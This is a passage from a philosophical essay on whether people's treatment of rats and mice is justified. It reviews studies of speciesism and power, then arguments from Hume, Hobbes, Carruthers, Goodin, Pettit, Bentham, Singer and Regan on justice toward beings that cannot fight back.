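People behaved in a more speciesist way when they had to choose. In the fourth study, 140 participants divided 100 points between pairs of charities, and the researchers then gave away $100 of real money in the same proportions. On average, the charity for severely mentally disabled humans got 72 points and the one for chimpanzees got 28. Participants rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent than these humans, and the difference in rated capacity to suffer was not statistically significant. In another pair, the charity for dogs got 69 points and the one for pigs got 31. Participants' speciesism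 scores predicted their allocations even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about intelligence and suffering.

Other studies support the idea that species itself influences people's moral judgments. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection than animals, even when the humans cannot suffer and arguably have no interests left. But people can prefer humans without thinking that animals are worth less in themselves. In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that many participants thought every individual should put its own species first. On that view, a chimpanzee should save another chimpanzee over a human, much as parents should save their own child.

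None of this is indifference in the strict sense, because someone who gives chimpanzees 28 points is giving them some weight. The scale measures how people rank animals, and a person who ranks rats below humans can still care enough about a rat's suffering to buy a trap that kills it faster.

### Distance, habit and large numbers

A person who never thinks about an animal doesn't need to underrate its mind or its importance. Bastian and colleagues point out that people can eat pork without thinking of pigs. Poison allows a similar separation, since the rat usually dies somewhere else, days after the householder puts down the bait. Hiring someone increases the distance. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people who chose an agent to divide a sum of money gave less to the other person than people who divided it themselves, and they didn't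 have to do anything that looked selfish. A restaurant owner who tells a contractor to "sort out the mice" is in a similar position, although a sum of money is very different from a living animal.

Learning what happens to animals does not always make people care more. The abattoir caption lowered participants' ratings, perhaps because they went on eating meat and needed some way to live with what they had read. Someone who can easily switch to another kind of trap has less need to excuse what they do.

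Custom also determines which animals people think about. Caviola, Everett and Faber note that dogs are food in some places and members of the family in others, and that horses have risen in status in Western countries as people have stopped eating them. They found that speciesism correlated modestly (r = .25) with system justification, the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair. Laws probably strengthen custom. A child who grows up where the law protects some rats but allows the sale of poison to kill others will easily come to think of them as different kinds of animal.

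If custom matters this much, young children should favor humans over animals less than adults do, and one study found this. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. The table shows some of their choices, leaving out those who could not decide.

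| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% human, 28% dog | 85% human, 8% dog |
| One human or one pig | 57% human, 18% pig | 93% human, 3% pig |

The children and adults had similar opinions of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about minds can't easily explain the gap. In a second, smaller study, children said what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The results were similar, so the children weren't merely reporting which animals they liked.

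In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated species from intelligence by telling participants a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. In both the United States and Spain, children favoured the human over the monkey less than adults did, regardless of how intelligent each was. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* mentions that researchers in Poland have also replicated the original result.

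Wilks and Caviola suggest that adolescents pick up the idea that humans are special from the society around them. Their data fit this but don't show it happening, because they tested nobody between nine and adulthood and found no significant change between five and nine. They also asked about dogs and pigs, which feature in many picture books, and included worms only in a check question. Choosing ten worms over a human counted as a sign that a child had not understood, though the researchers excluded only children who also chose ten plates over a human. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that older children are less willing than younger ones to exclude any being from moral concern entirely, so growing up doesn't simply make people more callous.

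When the boats held 100 dogs and one human, instead of one of each, 71 per cent of children saved the dogs, but 61 per cent of adults still saved the human. (The paper's abstract overstates this as "almost all adults".) These adults may have paid little attention to the number, or they may have thought that no number of dogs outweighs a person. A well-known survey from the early 1990s is a better test of whether numbers matter to people, because it didn't weigh animals against humans. Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If concern for rats is similar, most people will hardly care whether pest control kills ten million a year or a billion.

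### Does holding power reduce concern?

Power itself may make people careless of those below them. The best-known evidence is about taking another person's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall either having power over someone or being under someone else's power, and then to draw a capital E on their own forehead. A third of the students who had recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

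*Many Labs 3* (2016), a joint project by Ebersole and colleagues at many universities, repeated another of the paper's experiments with more than 2,000 participants and found no effect of power. How people draw a letter on their foreheads is also a poor measure of compassion. Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) studied compassion more directly by having pairs of strangers tell each other about times when they had suffered. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less compassion, but the researchers had not manipulated how powerful they felt, so the feeling of power may not have been the cause.

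Zheng, Guinote and Luo (2024), in *How Power Affects Moral Judgments*, compared moral choices in dilemmas with and without harm to life. In an experiment with 214 people, the low-power group's average ratings differed greatly, at 2.77 with harm and 5.40 without. The high-power group's ratings were 3.23 and 4.09, which was not a significant difference. The two groups were fairly close when there was harm, and most of the gap between them came from the dilemmas without it, so the results don't clearly show that powerful people are less sensitive to harm.

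Power can also make people more considerate. In an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), students sat either in a professor's chair or in a visitor's chair and chose tasks from a set, leaving the rest for someone else. Students who usually attend to other people's needs took on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while those who think in terms of fair exchange took on less. Sitting there seems to have reminded the first group of their responsibilities and the second group of their advantages. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found that giving people power made them better at reading others.

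In all of these studies the weaker party was another human, who could complain. In the roast meat experiment, all the participants had the same power over cows and sheep, but only those who expected to eat the meat lowered their ratings of the animals. The abattoir caption lowered ratings even though its readers weren't expecting a meal, but they were also meat eaters and had a habit to defend. Both results fit the idea that self-interest motivates people to underrate animals. Power may matter mainly because it leaves such judgments uncorrected, since the animals can't object.

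People can favour a hierarchy without being at the top of it. Psychologists call this preference social dominance orientation and measure it with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." In Caviola, Everett and Faber's third study, with 242 participants, it correlated with speciesism at .42, so the two share about 18 per cent of their variation. Speciesism also correlated with racism (.32) and sexism (.41). When the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation, the link with racism disappeared and the link with sexism halved. *Beyond the Choice of What You Put in Your Mouth*, a review of research on veganism, cites work in which speciesism was more closely associated with social dominance orientation than with right-wing authoritarianism. *Exploring the role of our contacts with pets in broadening concerns* reports a representative survey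 in which people who felt more solidarity with animals were less inclined to favour hierarchy.

However, caring about animals is not the same trait as caring about weaker beings in general. In Caviola, Everett and Faber's last study, 99 students in Britain chose whether to give feedback to a campaign for chimpanzees' legal rights or to one for homeless shelters. Those who chose the chimpanzees were less speciesist than those who chose the homeless, but they scored higher on social dominance orientation and lower on empathy. Perhaps some people who like hierarchies chose the chimpanzees to avoid the homeless rather than to help the chimpanzees.

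### When does a cause discredit a judgement?

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by pointing to what caused it. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may well be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so. A moral judgement likewise loses its support, though it isn't thereby shown to be false, if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true and the person has no other good reason for it.

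The roast beef experiment is well suited to a debunking argument. Participants' ratings of the cow's mind dropped by about a quarter of a point when they were about to eat beef, though nothing about the cow had changed. Being about to eat beef is no evidence about what cows can feel. But the argument discredits only that drop. Participants already believed that cows have simpler minds than humans before they were offered beef, and they could defend that belief on other grounds.

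The preference for humans is much harder to debunk. If adults do favour humans simply because they are human, that discredits their judgement only if species is morally irrelevant. Otherwise, they are responding to the right thing. Psychology can't show that species is morally irrelevant. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* likewise treats whether species membership drives people's judgements as a question for experiments, and Singer's claim that it does not justify them as a moral one.

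Caviola, Everett and Faber think that speciesism's link with racism and sexism can strengthen the philosophical case against it. It does so a little, since someone who ranks humans above rats only because they like hierarchy would do so whatever rats were like, and has no good reason for the view. But the correlations are moderate, and plenty of people who dislike hierarchy also put humans first. The findings about children don't settle much either. People may learn late that humans matter more than dogs, but a belief learned late can still be true.

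Careful thought doesn't seem to remove the preference for humans. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, asked participants to decide either emotionally or deliberatively. They suggest that deliberation leads people to rank humans above animals, but to give roughly equal status to dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs. Participants who followed their emotions were more likely to favour dogs over other animals. So cherishing one animal while ignoring another with similar capacities looks easier to debunk than favouring humans. But if likability explains both the affection for dogs and the neglect of pigs, someone could respond by caring less about dogs instead of more about pigs.

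Disgust is the hardest case, because disgust at rats is partly justified. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is a poor basis for law. She says it involves unreasonable ideas about contamination, and that dominant groups have long used it to project their discomfort with their own mortality and animal nature onto people they want to exclude. She accepts a small role for it in laws about nuisances. Delon extends her argument to rats. He thinks disgust is the main reason people class some animals as "pests", and that it is no better a guide to how people may treat rats than to how they may treat a despised minority.

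The obvious reply is that rats do contaminate things. Delon lists more than 50 pathogens and parasites that they carry, and cites losses to rodents of about $27 billion a year in the United States and a common estimate that rats eat or spoil up to a fifth of the world's food. Worry about droppings in the flour is therefore often justified, unlike a slur that likens a minority to vermin, which is false. Delon calls it entirely reasonable to fear for one's crops, but unreasonable to fear for one's life because there are rats in the neighbourhood.

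Even an unreasonable fear can matter. Delon cites evidence that living with rats harms people's mental health, especially in poor neighbourhoods where landlords neglect repairs. A tenant who lies awake listening to scratching is suffering even if the rats are unlikely to hurt her, and ending that suffering benefits her.

But these are all reasons to keep rats out of the house, so they belong in B and have no bearing on how much a rat's pain matters. A farmer who gives rats' welfare 1 out of 10 because they spoil his grain has counted the grain twice, once as a reason to get rid of them and again as a reason not to care how they die.

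## Do the powerful owe justice to those who cannot fight back?

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. The historian Thucydides presents the talks that followed as a dialogue, probably largely his own reconstruction. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether the attack was just. They said that questions of right arise only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak ...". The Melians would not submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled 500 colonists on the island.

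Since the envoys would talk only about interests, the Melians argued that everyone gains if people in danger can appeal to what is fair, and that Athens might need to make such an appeal itself if it ever fell. The envoys replied that they would take the risk. Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet, and another historian, Xenophon, writes that its citizens lay awake, afraid that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians.

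The powerful have a reason to treat the weak justly if they might one day be weak themselves. This is a good argument between cities, because a strong city can become a weak one. But it doesn't apply to rats, because people don't have to worry that rats will one day have power over them. If the powerful owe rats anything, it must be for another reason.

### Hume's powerless creatures

The Athenians may only have been describing how states behave. David Hume turned a similar thought into a theory of justice, with a much gentler conclusion. *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), argues that justice is a virtue only because it is useful, and tests this by imagining different conditions. If everything people wanted were in endless supply, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about strangers as much as themselves, nobody would need promises or fences. After a shipwreck,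 people may grab whatever will keep them afloat, and a good man who falls among bandits may seize any sword within reach. Justice is useful only between these extremes, where goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately selfish. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

Hume then adds another condition by imagining a species living among us that is rational, but so weak in body and mind that it can't resist us or ever make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but we would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it, and only our compassion would hold us back. Hume would not call this a society, because a society needs some degree of equality.

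Hume applies the idea to three real groups. He says animals are plainly in this position, and he leaves it to others to decide how far they can reason. He says Europeans were so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to think the same relationship held between them, and they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The third group is women, whom men in many nations have reduced to something like slavery. Hume says men are strong enough to maintain this when they act together, but women are usually charming enough to break up the alliance and win a share of society's rights.

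Hume evidently thinks the Europeans made a mistake, but on his theory it can only have been a factual one: they thought the people they conquered were more helpless than they were. If those people had been as helpless as the Europeans thought, conquering them would have been inhumane but not unjust. That seems a poor account of what is wrong with conquest. The theory also makes women's rights depend on their powers of persuasion.

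Hume's view still rules out indifference, because the laws of humanity require gentle treatment, and a householder who gives no thought to how a mouse dies is not treating it gently. But Hume uses "justice" more narrowly than we do. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) notes that his rules of justice exist to secure external possessions, not the goods of body or mind. A mouse has few possessions for such rules to protect. On Hume's view, it also has no claim that it, or someone speaking for it, could press against a householder who isn't feeling kind.

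### The argument from mutual advantage

Hume's reasoning, as later writers have developed it, goes roughly like this:

1. Rules of justice bind people only because everyone who keeps them gains by doing so.
2. A stronger party gains by restraining itself towards another being only if that being could otherwise retaliate, or could withhold something the stronger party wants.
3. Some beings can do neither.
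4. So the stronger party has no duty of justice towards those beings.

Suppose the stronger party can get T by simply taking what it wants, at an expected cost R from retaliation, and would get C under agreed terms. Agreement pays only if

C > T − R

If the weaker party can't retaliate, R is zero. If it also can't withhold anything, T will normally be at least as large as C, unless willing co-operation produces more than force does.

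This means that neither being useful nor being harmful entitles a being to justice. A farmer can take a cow's milk without its agreement. Rats do billions of dollars' worth of damage, but they don't do it in revenge and won't stop if people treat them better, so people gain nothing by showing them restraint.

The first step is the weak one. Hume says that justice serves the *public* good, and then that "no inconvenience" results from the masters' unlimited power. The second claim is obviously false if we count inconvenience to the creatures. It is true only if the creatures are not part of the public, which is more or less what he was trying to show. A defender could reply that rules of justice only ever start among people who benefit from them. That may be true, but how a rule started does not determine whom it can protect.

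Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, similarly notes that Hume seems to assume rules will not cover the weak if the weak take no part in making them. But laws that adults agree on can give rights to children, who do not make laws. Baier also notes that Hume's earlier *Treatise* listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. She thinks he added rough equality as a third condition because he was thinking about men and women. The *Treatise* had described special duties of chastity that custom lays on women, which raised the question of whether women had ever been parties to that custom.

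Baier charitably reads Hume as saying that the weak cannot *depend on* rules that the strong make for their own benefit. This makes the passage a warning about what the strong are likely to do. That reading fits Hume's talk of "lawless will" and "severe tyranny", but it fits less well with his statement that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice", which sounds like a claim about what we owe.

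Whatever Hume meant, people can make rules for the benefit of beings that took no part in making them. Scotland's ban on glue traps, for example, can protect rats because the people who must obey it have rough equals who can prosecute them. Hume's condition of rough equality holds between the householder and the court, even though it does not hold between the householder and the rat.

Without such a rule, the weak can rely only on humanity, and Zagorac doubts that this is enough. In Hume's account, people can feel for almost any creature but mostly act for those close to them, and doing only that is not in itself a vice. Hume treats some kindness as a duty, such as a father's care for his children, but most of it as optional. Treating the weak gently also leaves the imbalance of power unchanged, and people are expected to do it only when their own interests are not at stake. In the Dutch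 survey, many farm clients showed humanity towards their pets but not towards their rats.

### Hobbes and Gauthier

Thomas Hobbes started from rough equality a century before Hume. In *Leviathan* (1651), he holds that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. Without a government, everyone is therefore in danger and has a reason to make peace.

Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, an agreement in which at least one side trusts the other to perform later. Without a covenant, nothing is unjust. He thinks covenants with animals are impossible because animals don't understand speech and so cannot accept or transfer rights. A rat is therefore excluded because it lacks language, not because it is weak. Weak people who can talk can make covenants, and Hobbes thinks these are valid even when made out of fear. A prisoner must pay the ransom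 he promised, and a weak prince must keep a peace made on bad terms. On his view, if the Melians had accepted the Athenians' terms, the agreement would have bound both sides.

Power also matters in Hobbes's answer to the "fool", who sees no reason to keep a covenant once he is strong enough to break it safely. Hobbes replies that nobody can hope to survive on his own strength, and that no group will knowingly take in a man who cheats his allies. This is a sensible warning to human beings, but it would not worry anyone who needed no allies. Hobbes more or less accepts this in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, where he says that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. He is explaining God's authority, but people have similar power over mice.

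The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the argument its most careful modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that rational people who care only about their own aims would accept limits on how they pursue them, because everyone does better under shared limits. He adds a proviso that people may not better themselves by making those they deal with worse off, even before any bargain. But he thinks it is rational to respect the proviso only towards those one can expect to co-operate with. He accepts that this leaves animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

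Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical, so a being isn't excluded just because it can't sign anything. We can ask what it would agree to even if it can't speak. Hobbes's point about language therefore no longer matters much, and the problem for a mouse is that it has nothing to bargain with.

### Carruthers on animals and infants

Peter Carruthers, a British philosopher, also bases morality on an agreement, but one in which strength doesn't earn anyone a place. He considers two versions, and threats are useless in both. In John Rawls's version, people choose the rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how strong, clever or rich they will be. In T. M. Scanlon's, they know all this but look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject.

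In *The Animals Issue*, an essay that restates his earlier book of the same name, Carruthers says that any rational inhabitants of Mars would have full moral standing, his term for moral status. By the same test, Hume's feeble but rational creatures would have it too, however little they could do to us. Animals would not, though Carruthers grants that most of them can suffer. He counts a being as a rational agent only if it can govern its behaviour by general rules and think about what would happen if most of a community followed them, and he believes that even chimpanzees can't do this.

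Babies and people with severe dementia or severe cognitive disabilities can't do it either, but Carruthers wants to include them. Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of that book, considers four ways to do so and rejects two. The first he rejects is Rawls's suggestion that the people behind the veil choose on behalf of whole family lines. Carruthers thinks this works for Rawls but not for Scanlon, because real people who know they will never have children could object. The second is that everyone would want protection for their own senile old age. But some people say they would rather be killed, and Carruthers doubts that someone who became senile would still be the same person.

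He accepts a slippery-slope argument. There is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between a slow adult and a severely disabled one. If people gave rights in proportion to rationality, others would soon draw further lines, perhaps to exclude people of low intelligence or people they considered deviant. He sees no such danger in leaving animals out, because the line between humans and other animals is sharp.

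He also argues from social stability. People love their children and aged parents too much to live with rules that denied them standing. Protecting a child only for its parents' sake would not be enough, since that is how we protect property. If you are stuck in a mine and someone's beloved Mercedes is blocking the way out, you may wreck the car rather than wait five days for its owner to move it. No parent would accept the same reasoning about a child.

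An obvious objection is that many societies have practised infanticide without collapsing. Carruthers answers that these societies relied on traditions and religious beliefs that would not survive open debate in a modern society. He adds that most were close to starvation, and that people who kill to survive can still believe that the victim has moral standing.

More awkwardly, the stability argument makes moral standing depend partly on power again. In the later essay Carruthers predicts that if the state could use infants or the senile for medical experiments, their relatives would "resist with violence". So babies have standing partly because adults would fight for them. Some people fight for animals too, but Carruthers doesn't count them because they act on moral beliefs, which the people making the contract have to set aside. He also says that love for pets is shallower than love for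 children and may not be universal. His position is consistent, but it implies that the stability argument would give babies no standing if parents generally cared no more about them than about pets.

Other philosophers have attacked the attempt to give moral standing to all humans and no animals. Boonin-Vail argues in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* that Carruthers's own arguments would give animals as much standing as some humans. Norcross argues that contract theory can't justify giving more weight to severely disabled humans than to animals with equal abilities, and that its well-known versions beg the question against animals.

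### Could someone speak for the animals?

Some of the people behind the veil of ignorance could act as trustees for animals, much as a lawyer can represent a dog when relatives quarrel over its dead owner's will. Carruthers has three objections. The trustees would have no reason to settle for less than equal standing for animals, which is more than most people would accept. Others could demand trustees for plants, microbes, mountains and ancient buildings. And nobody would appoint a trustee for animals without already believing that animals deserve protection, so the contract would no longer explain why they do.

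The objection about mountains is weak if only sentient beings have interests, because a trustee for a mountain would have nothing to ask for. The first objection is also weak, since common opinion about animals is part of what is in dispute. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, though one could reply that a contract open only to rational agents also has its result built in. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), thinks contract theorists conflate the people who choose the rules with the beings the rules are for. Once we separate the two, there is nothing odd about rational adults making rules for the sake of others.

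Regan would change the veil instead, so that it also hides which species people will belong to. They would then protect every species, because they might belong to any of them. Carruthers replies that the veil hides only what people widely agree is morally irrelevant, such as sex or race, and that most people think species is relevant. He also thinks morality exists so that humans can live together, and that a contract made in ignorance of species would no longer explain where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it.

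I think this last point divides the two sides. Carruthers wants to derive morality from premises that are not themselves moral, and a mouse can contribute little to that. Someone who thinks the mouse's pain is already a reason not to cause it doesn't need a contract to supply that reason.

Carruthers himself sees the appeal of the opposing view. He imagines Astrid, a rich woman who leaves the solar system for good in a private rocket with her cat and the *Mona Lisa*. She gets bored and uses the painting as a dartboard. He is prepared to say that this is not wrong, since nobody will ever see the painting again. Then she uses the cat as a dartboard too, and he agrees that this is very wrong, although no animal lover will ever find out. He later explains that it shows her to be cruel, and that cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to be cruel to other people.

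This explanation depends on cruelty to animals and cruelty to people going together, and Carruthers thinks they do so only in some cultures. Where people don't keep pets or use animals to teach children kindness, he says, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the meat need not be cruel. The same reasoning would excuse a lot of pest control. If a farmer's feelings about rats are unconnected to his feelings about people, leaving rats to bleed to death over several days reveals no vice in him, and on this account he does nothing wrong.

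### People who have nothing to bargain with

The British political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), objects that the mutual-advantage view removes justice where power is most unequal, which is where we normally think it matters most. Nussbaum makes the same objection about people with disabilities. Someone with a severe cognitive disability may be no threat to anyone and may need care that costs far more than they could produce. If step 1 is right, their carers can be kind to them but cannot owe them justice.

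One response is to accept that the powerful owe no justice to those who cannot fight back, as Gauthier does, and hope that kindness will be enough. Zagorac describes a gentler response by Simon Hope, who stresses that Hume wrote of a separate *species*. Hope suggests that humans depend on one another too much for such a gap in power to arise between them, and that the only real inequality of this kind is between humans and animals. Jacqueline Taylor similarly thinks that human beings can make their resentment felt, "except in extreme cases". But the extreme cases are the people Nussbaum is worried about. They could still be owed justice as members of a species whose *other* members can fight back, but then their protection would no longer depend on anything they can do themselves, and we would need a reason why belonging to a species should matter so much.

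Most people are surer that a severely disabled child has claims of justice than of any theory of where justice comes from, so they should give up step 1 as an account of all justice. Mutual advantage may still explain much about property and promises. Giving up step 1 means that the weakness of mice is no reason to exclude them from justice, but it does not show that justice covers them.

### Does power create duties?

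Some philosophers argue that helplessness makes the duties of the strong heavier. Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) starts from the special duties that people have to their families, friends, patients and clients. Goodin thinks that in all these relationships, one person's interests depend heavily on what another does. The common view that people take on these duties by agreeing to them doesn't fit families, since no child ever made an agreement with its parents. Goodin thinks even a promise binds largely because someone is relying on it. He concludes that we have a special responsibility to protect those who are particularly vulnerable to our choices, and he extends this to foreigners, future generations and animals.

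This can't be quite right as it stands, because some people are vulnerable to us in ways that give them no claim. A baker's income may depend entirely on whether a rival opens across the street, but the rival has no duty to protect it. We first need to know which interests deserve protection, and we can't work that out from vulnerability alone. The mouse is vulnerable to the householder both because it could lose its supply of flour and because it could die slowly in a trap. Hardly anyone thinks the householder must protect the supply of flour. But if the mouse's interest in avoiding pain counts, Goodin can say, as Martin does, that the duty falls on the householder because he has the power.

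British law follows this pattern to some extent when it protects a wild rat once someone has trapped it. The trap gives one person control over what happens to the rat but does not change the rat's capacity to suffer.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, took the newborn child as the model for all responsibility. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that a newborn, merely by breathing, places everyone around it under a duty to care for it. Its parents owe it care even if it never gives them anything in return. Jonas was mainly worried about technology, which had put future generations and much of nature in the power of people now alive. He thought responsibility must grow with power.

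The usual complaint is that Jonas moves from the fact that a baby is helpless to a duty to care for it without explaining the step. He would answer that anyone who looks at the baby can see the duty. People tend to see it in a baby but not in a nest of young rats, and Carruthers would attribute this to the strong feelings that evolution has given us about our own young. A parent's duty also has reasons behind it that do not apply to rats, since parents bring the child into existence and the child will normally grow up to be their equal.

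Hume and Jonas disagree less than they seem to about what the strong owe the helpless. Like Jonas, Hume thinks that a father has a duty to care for his children. They disagree about whether the weak have a claim to such care or merely benefit from a virtue in the strong. This difference matters in practice mainly when the strong are not virtuous.

### Living at another's mercy

Philosophers in the republican tradition object to the power the strong hold over the weak even when the strong are kind. The best-known modern statement of this view is Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit imagines a slave whose master is good-natured and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and nothing forces him to consider the slave's interests. Republicans call this domination, and it remains even if the master is very unlikely to change his mind.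 Hume's line about creatures who keep their possessions only by "our permission" describes domination well.

A kind householder has the sort of power over a mouse that domination requires, since he can kill it whenever he likes, in most places by quite slow methods. Part of what makes this power objectionable is the risk to the mouse, as Healey and Pepper argue about pets. If there is a chance p that he will lose patience and do the mouse a harm H, he exposes it to an expected harm of pH. If H is 40, the figure for the slow trap in the earlier example, and p is one in ten, the expected harm is 4. The mouse has an interest in p being smaller, whether or not it knows about the risk.

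But even if p were zero, republicans would say that the slave has a complaint. The slave knows that he depends on his master's mercy. He has to watch the master's moods and perhaps flatter him, and other people treat him as someone whose word doesn't count. None of this applies to a mouse behind the skirting board. A dog that cringes when its owner comes home may be a little closer to the slave, but it is already suffering, and we can count that as a harm without any theory of domination. Unchecked power over animals therefore seems wrong mainly because it is dangerous. I doubt that it wrongs an animal that nobody will ever harm.

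The republican remedy also only partly works for animals. Pettit thinks that power stops being domination when the people under it can contest how others use it, for example in court or at an election. Animals cannot do this. Other people can do it for them by making laws, inspecting premises or taking owners to court, and these checks lower p for animals as they do for babies. But the inspector also has power over the animal and is not answerable to it. Among humans, voters can ultimately dismiss those who hold power over them, and a baby will one day be a voter. Animals will never be able to do this, so people can make their power over animals much safer but cannot make it legitimate in the republican sense.

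### Kindness without consent

Zagorac takes another worry about kindness from the philosopher Michael Ridge. In the example, the crew of an advanced spaceship finds a rational but less advanced people whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The crew can take them to another planet where they would live just as well. The people understand the danger but refuse to go, and the crew, meaning well, moves them by force. Humanity in Hume's sense gives the crew no reason to accept the refusal, because it is a concern for what the strong believe is good for the weak. Zagorac adds that nothing in it guards against the strong being mistaken. A right to refuse would have protected these people, but on Hume's view creatures this weak have no rights.

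It is less clear that paternalism can wrong a mouse. The people on the doomed planet had considered their situation and made a decision, which the crew overrode. A mouse struggling in someone's hand has not decided against being rescued. We hold babies still for injections, and nobody thinks this insults their judgment. With animals and babies, the main danger is that the stronger party misjudges their interests. Releasing a mouse in a distant field probably feels better to a householder than killing it with a quick snap trap, but the trap might have been kinder if the mouse then dies of cold or hunger.

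*Consent across power differentials*, a short online essay, explains why it is difficult for even a well-meaning powerful agent to find out what a weaker party wants. A babysitter may know from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different situations, so whatever test of the child's wishes she uses, she can affect the result, perhaps without meaning to. The essay suggests that respecting someone's wishes must include leaving them room to object later and to change their mind. It also considers whether the only real solution is to reduce the difference in power, though it expresses doubt that anyone could remove it completely.

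Researchers could let a rat choose between a small cage and a larger one. Its choice would be evidence of what it likes, and better than guessing. But the researchers chose the options, and a rat that prefers the larger cage has not agreed to live in a cage.

A wild rat at least has somewhere else to go. De Ruyver's experts would rather a householder clear away the food and then block the holes while the rat is out than put down poison. A householder who does this doesn't have to judge what sort of life or death would be best for the rat. It may still go hungry, though he will probably never know if it does.

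## What makes a being count morally?

English law in the eighteenth century did very little for animals. In *A Utilitarian View*, an extract from a book of 1789, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued that this was because laws have been the work of "mutual fear", which animals have never been able to use much to their advantage. He didn't think this excused the law, and thought only "the hand of tyranny" could have kept animals from having rights.

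Philosophers call the feature that gives a being moral status the ground of that status. They have proposed several grounds, and what people owe a rat depends on which one is right.

### Sentience

Bentham thought the question that decides whether a creature counts morally is "Can they suffer?" The French had already seen that black skin did not justify leaving someone to "the caprice of a tormentor", and he thought the number of a creature's legs or the hairiness of its skin did not justify it either. He also rejected reason and speech as tests. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old baby, and he thought that even if it were not, this would be irrelevant.

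Singer (2023), in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of the opening of his *Animal Liberation Now*, argues that a being needs the capacity for suffering or pleasure to have any interests, and that this capacity is enough to give it at least one. A child who kicks a stone along the road doesn't act against the stone's interests, because nothing that happens to a stone affects its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would hurt.

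Singer then applies the rule he thinks underlies human equality, that similar interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. People differ in strength, intelligence and character, so "all humans are equal" must be a claim about how to treat people rather than a description of them. He sees no good reason to limit the rule to our own species. Giving interests equal weight can mean treating beings differently. Concern for children requires us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require only food, space and the company of other pigs.

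On this view, a rat's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human. Whether it is wrong to kill the rat is less clear. Bentham thought people could kill animals that "molest us", since we would be worse off if they lived and they are "never the worse for being dead". He saw no reason why we should be allowed to torment them. Someone who agreed with him could use a snap trap that kills quickly but would need a very strong reason to use anticoagulants, which kill slowly. Bentham's remark about death fits badly with his own theory, however, because if pleasure is good, a rat that dies young loses the pleasure it would have had.

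The hardest part of Singer's view to accept is that a rat's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a baby. Many people can't believe this. Singer would call their reaction a prejudice, and it may be one. But anyone who argues that similar pains deserve equal weight has to persuade people who trust their judgment about the baby more than they trust that principle.

Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, objects instead that judging by sentience alone ranks a violent psychopath above a guide dog. He thinks moral status should also depend on how reliably a being reduces suffering overall. He ranks honeybees above mosquitoes, though the two may be about equally sentient, because bees pollinate plants that feed many other creatures, while mosquitoes spread disease. In his view, a being that causes enough suffering can have negative status, which may justify confining or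 killing it.

Being a pest doesn't lower a rat's moral status, because the harm it does already counts when we consider the interests of those it harms. A farmer who cares less about rats' pain because they spoil his grain counts that harm twice. Similarly, pollination is a good reason to spare bees for the sake of the creatures that eat the plants, but it doesn't give the bees themselves a higher status.

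### Being the subject of a life

Regan holds that every subject-of-a-life, a being with wants and memories as well as feelings, has inherent value, which doesn't come in degrees or depend on how happy, talented or useful the individual is. The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren explains in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position* that he rejects degrees of inherent value because people since Aristotle have defended slavery and the rule of men over women with theories that rank individuals by intelligence or virtue. Regan thinks that anyone who rejects those injustices must also reject such rankings, including for animals.

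On Regan's view, an adult rat seems to count morally, since his examples include chipmunks and beavers. A spoiled bag of flour would therefore not justify killing it.

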